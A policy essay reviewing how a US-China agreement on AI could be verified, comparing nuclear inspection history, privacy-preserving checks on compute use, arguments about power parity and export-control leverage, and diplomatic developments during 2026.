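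Nuclear inspection sometimes went the other way, since the strongest systems Baker reviewed grew out of weaker ones. But the superpowers accepted more inspection just as the Cold War was ending, so it is hard to say how much the inspections themselves built trust. Daley's loop is a plausible danger, and it would probably be worst between governments already looking for reasons to refuse inspection.

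### Checks that reveal less

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that inspectors could learn whether a state complies without learning its other secrets, and that the state could confirm this for itself. Nuclear researchers have worked on the same problem by developing information barriers, devices that measure a warhead but show the inspector only whether it passed.

Lawfare argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors. Both sides can read a program line by line beforehand and confirm that it keeps only the agreed result, but they can't make an inspector forget what they saw. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. All three inspected the code before it was run on private data from more than one organisation.

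Some checks disclose far more information than others. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips reports every day how many were busy. Each report can take 100,001 values, or up to 16.6 bits, so a year of reports could disclose about 6,060 bits and would show when each training run started, stopped or failed. If a sealed computer kept the counts and reported only once a month, with a yes or no, whether the site had stayed within the limit, it would disclose at most 12 bits a year. This check would be slower, because a monthly report could arrive a third of the way through a 90-day run.

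This is a good partial answer to Daley because it weakens the claim that more assurance must mean more exposure, at least at declared sites. But the demonstration involved organisations that wanted it to work, and reading the code does not prove that the hardware runs it faithfully or that its input data are real. Daley mentions other work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

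Privacy-preserving software also helps least with undeclared sites. To rule out a hidden data centre in a military complex, inspectors have to go in and look, and the software can't stop them from remembering what they see.

On the political side, Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking, but acknowledge that this gets harder as the possible consequences get worse. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon also recommend assembling technical advisers early and propose an exchange between verification experts. Daley similarly wants independent teams to test proposed methods and state the methods' error rates before negotiations begin, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical doubt each time a deal is near.

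The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing much of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system before states agreed on the treaty. That work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. Expert work also cannot settle the hardest disagreement. If one side believes that a single missed training run could have irreversible consequences, it has a serious reason to plan for the worst case.

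### Whether arms control needs equals

Some analysts think the United States and China are too unequal in AI for a deal. Mahmood (2026), for example, argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past arms control treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals. The examples are SALT II, START, New START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which all set matching limits for both sides.

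States have made arms agreements even when their power or the terms were unequal. When the superpowers banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States, and Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted equality with the Americans. In 2015 Iran agreed with much stronger countries to strict inspection of its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

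Mahmood allows for some of these by adding that a weaker state may accept a disadvantage once it decides it cannot win. Adding that exception makes the rule fit almost any outcome, so it predicts little. The narrower claim, that a leader never bargains away its overall lead, has more support. Britain is the best counterexample, but it could not have afforded a building race with the United States.

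Equality is also harder to define for AI than for warheads. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire puts China just eight months behind the United States, but expects it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. A shared ceiling on training would restrict the two countries to different degrees, depending on which measure matters more.

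### A wider lead as leverage

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants the United States to increase its lead in AI before seeking a serious agreement. In this view, tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply because it expected to be caught and punished if it cheated.

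The United States sent technical experts to the only US-China dialogue on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire adds that Chinese strategists see arms control as a tool great powers use to protect their advantages. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, it has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it.

This is a reasonable account of why China might refuse now, but it is much less clear that a wider gap would change its answer. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly, the largest lead possible, yet the Soviet Union rejected its plan and built a bomb within three years. China Books Review's *Before parity* warns that the further behind China believes it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards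 self-sufficiency.

The United States could also lose interest in a deal as its lead grew. By Daley's reasoning, a country that expects a lasting monopoly gains little from a deal that warns its rival. McGuire does not explain why the United States would keep negotiating if it had a two-year lead.

McGuire's other route to a deal is a shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the superpowers agreed on a hotline and the partial test ban within nine months. He considers waiting for such a shock too dangerous. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* leans towards reassurance rather than pressure, recommending that Washington assure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Chinese government, while still competing with China commercially.

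### Diplomacy in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. The two countries had stopped admitting each other's inspectors under the treaty in 2020. In May, the five-yearly conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, this was despite the chair cutting the final text down to the treaty's most basic principles. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons.

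After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the leaders of the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "two leading AI powers" needed to promote development and improve governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). However, Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they both used the word "stability" but meant different things by it.

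ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that at a second summit, in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. The White House and Chinese texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both promise, in nearly identical terms, an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which needs no inspectors. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

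On 29 September, three days after the Washington summit's results came out, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee.

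The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord gives China nothing to verify. Still, outside auditors would need some of the same access as foreign inspectors, and their work could show which secrets are hard to protect.

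In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience in New York that cooperation should be central to the relationship, according to Ifeng's *Bessent: US to focus on "superintelligence" in talks with China at Shenzhen APEC* (2026, in Chinese).

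Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than McGuire expected, as he had doubted that the two countries would extend their 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons to anything else. But the agreement is a rule on use, and nobody outside a military headquarters could easily tell whether a person had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

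Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead, and his government tightened its chip controls in the same week. In September Trump had given the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails. Opponents in Washington go further and reject arms control for AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) titled their paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, and NIPP (2026), the think tank that published it, argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong model for a contest over chips, factories, energy and talent. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for slower development, says that democracies must stay ahead. The two governments have so far agreed to talk, warn each other and keep people in charge, none of which has required either to open a data centre to inspectors.

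### What would show that a bargain exists

Each government could privately tell a mediator the fewest inspections it needs at the other's sites and the most it would allow at its own. A bargain is possible if each would allow at least as many as the other needs. In 1963, the Soviet Union said publicly that it would allow three inspections, and the United States said it needed seven. For AI, the governments would also have to say how large a hidden training run they could tolerate and how soon they would need to know about it.

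Negotiators often misstate such numbers, so the access a government actually grants would be better evidence. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each. Two years later both countries ratified their 1974 limit on underground tests. The United States and China could try something similar at one data centre each, using chips that hold no secrets. The host would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden training, the visitors would try to tell the two apart, and the host would record everything the visitors learned.

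The incident channel offers an earlier and easier test. A government that used it to report a serious failure by one of its own models before the other government found out would show some willingness to give a rival embarrassing information. A refusal to host even a staged experiment would suggest that the obstacle is political and that better sensors would not remove it.
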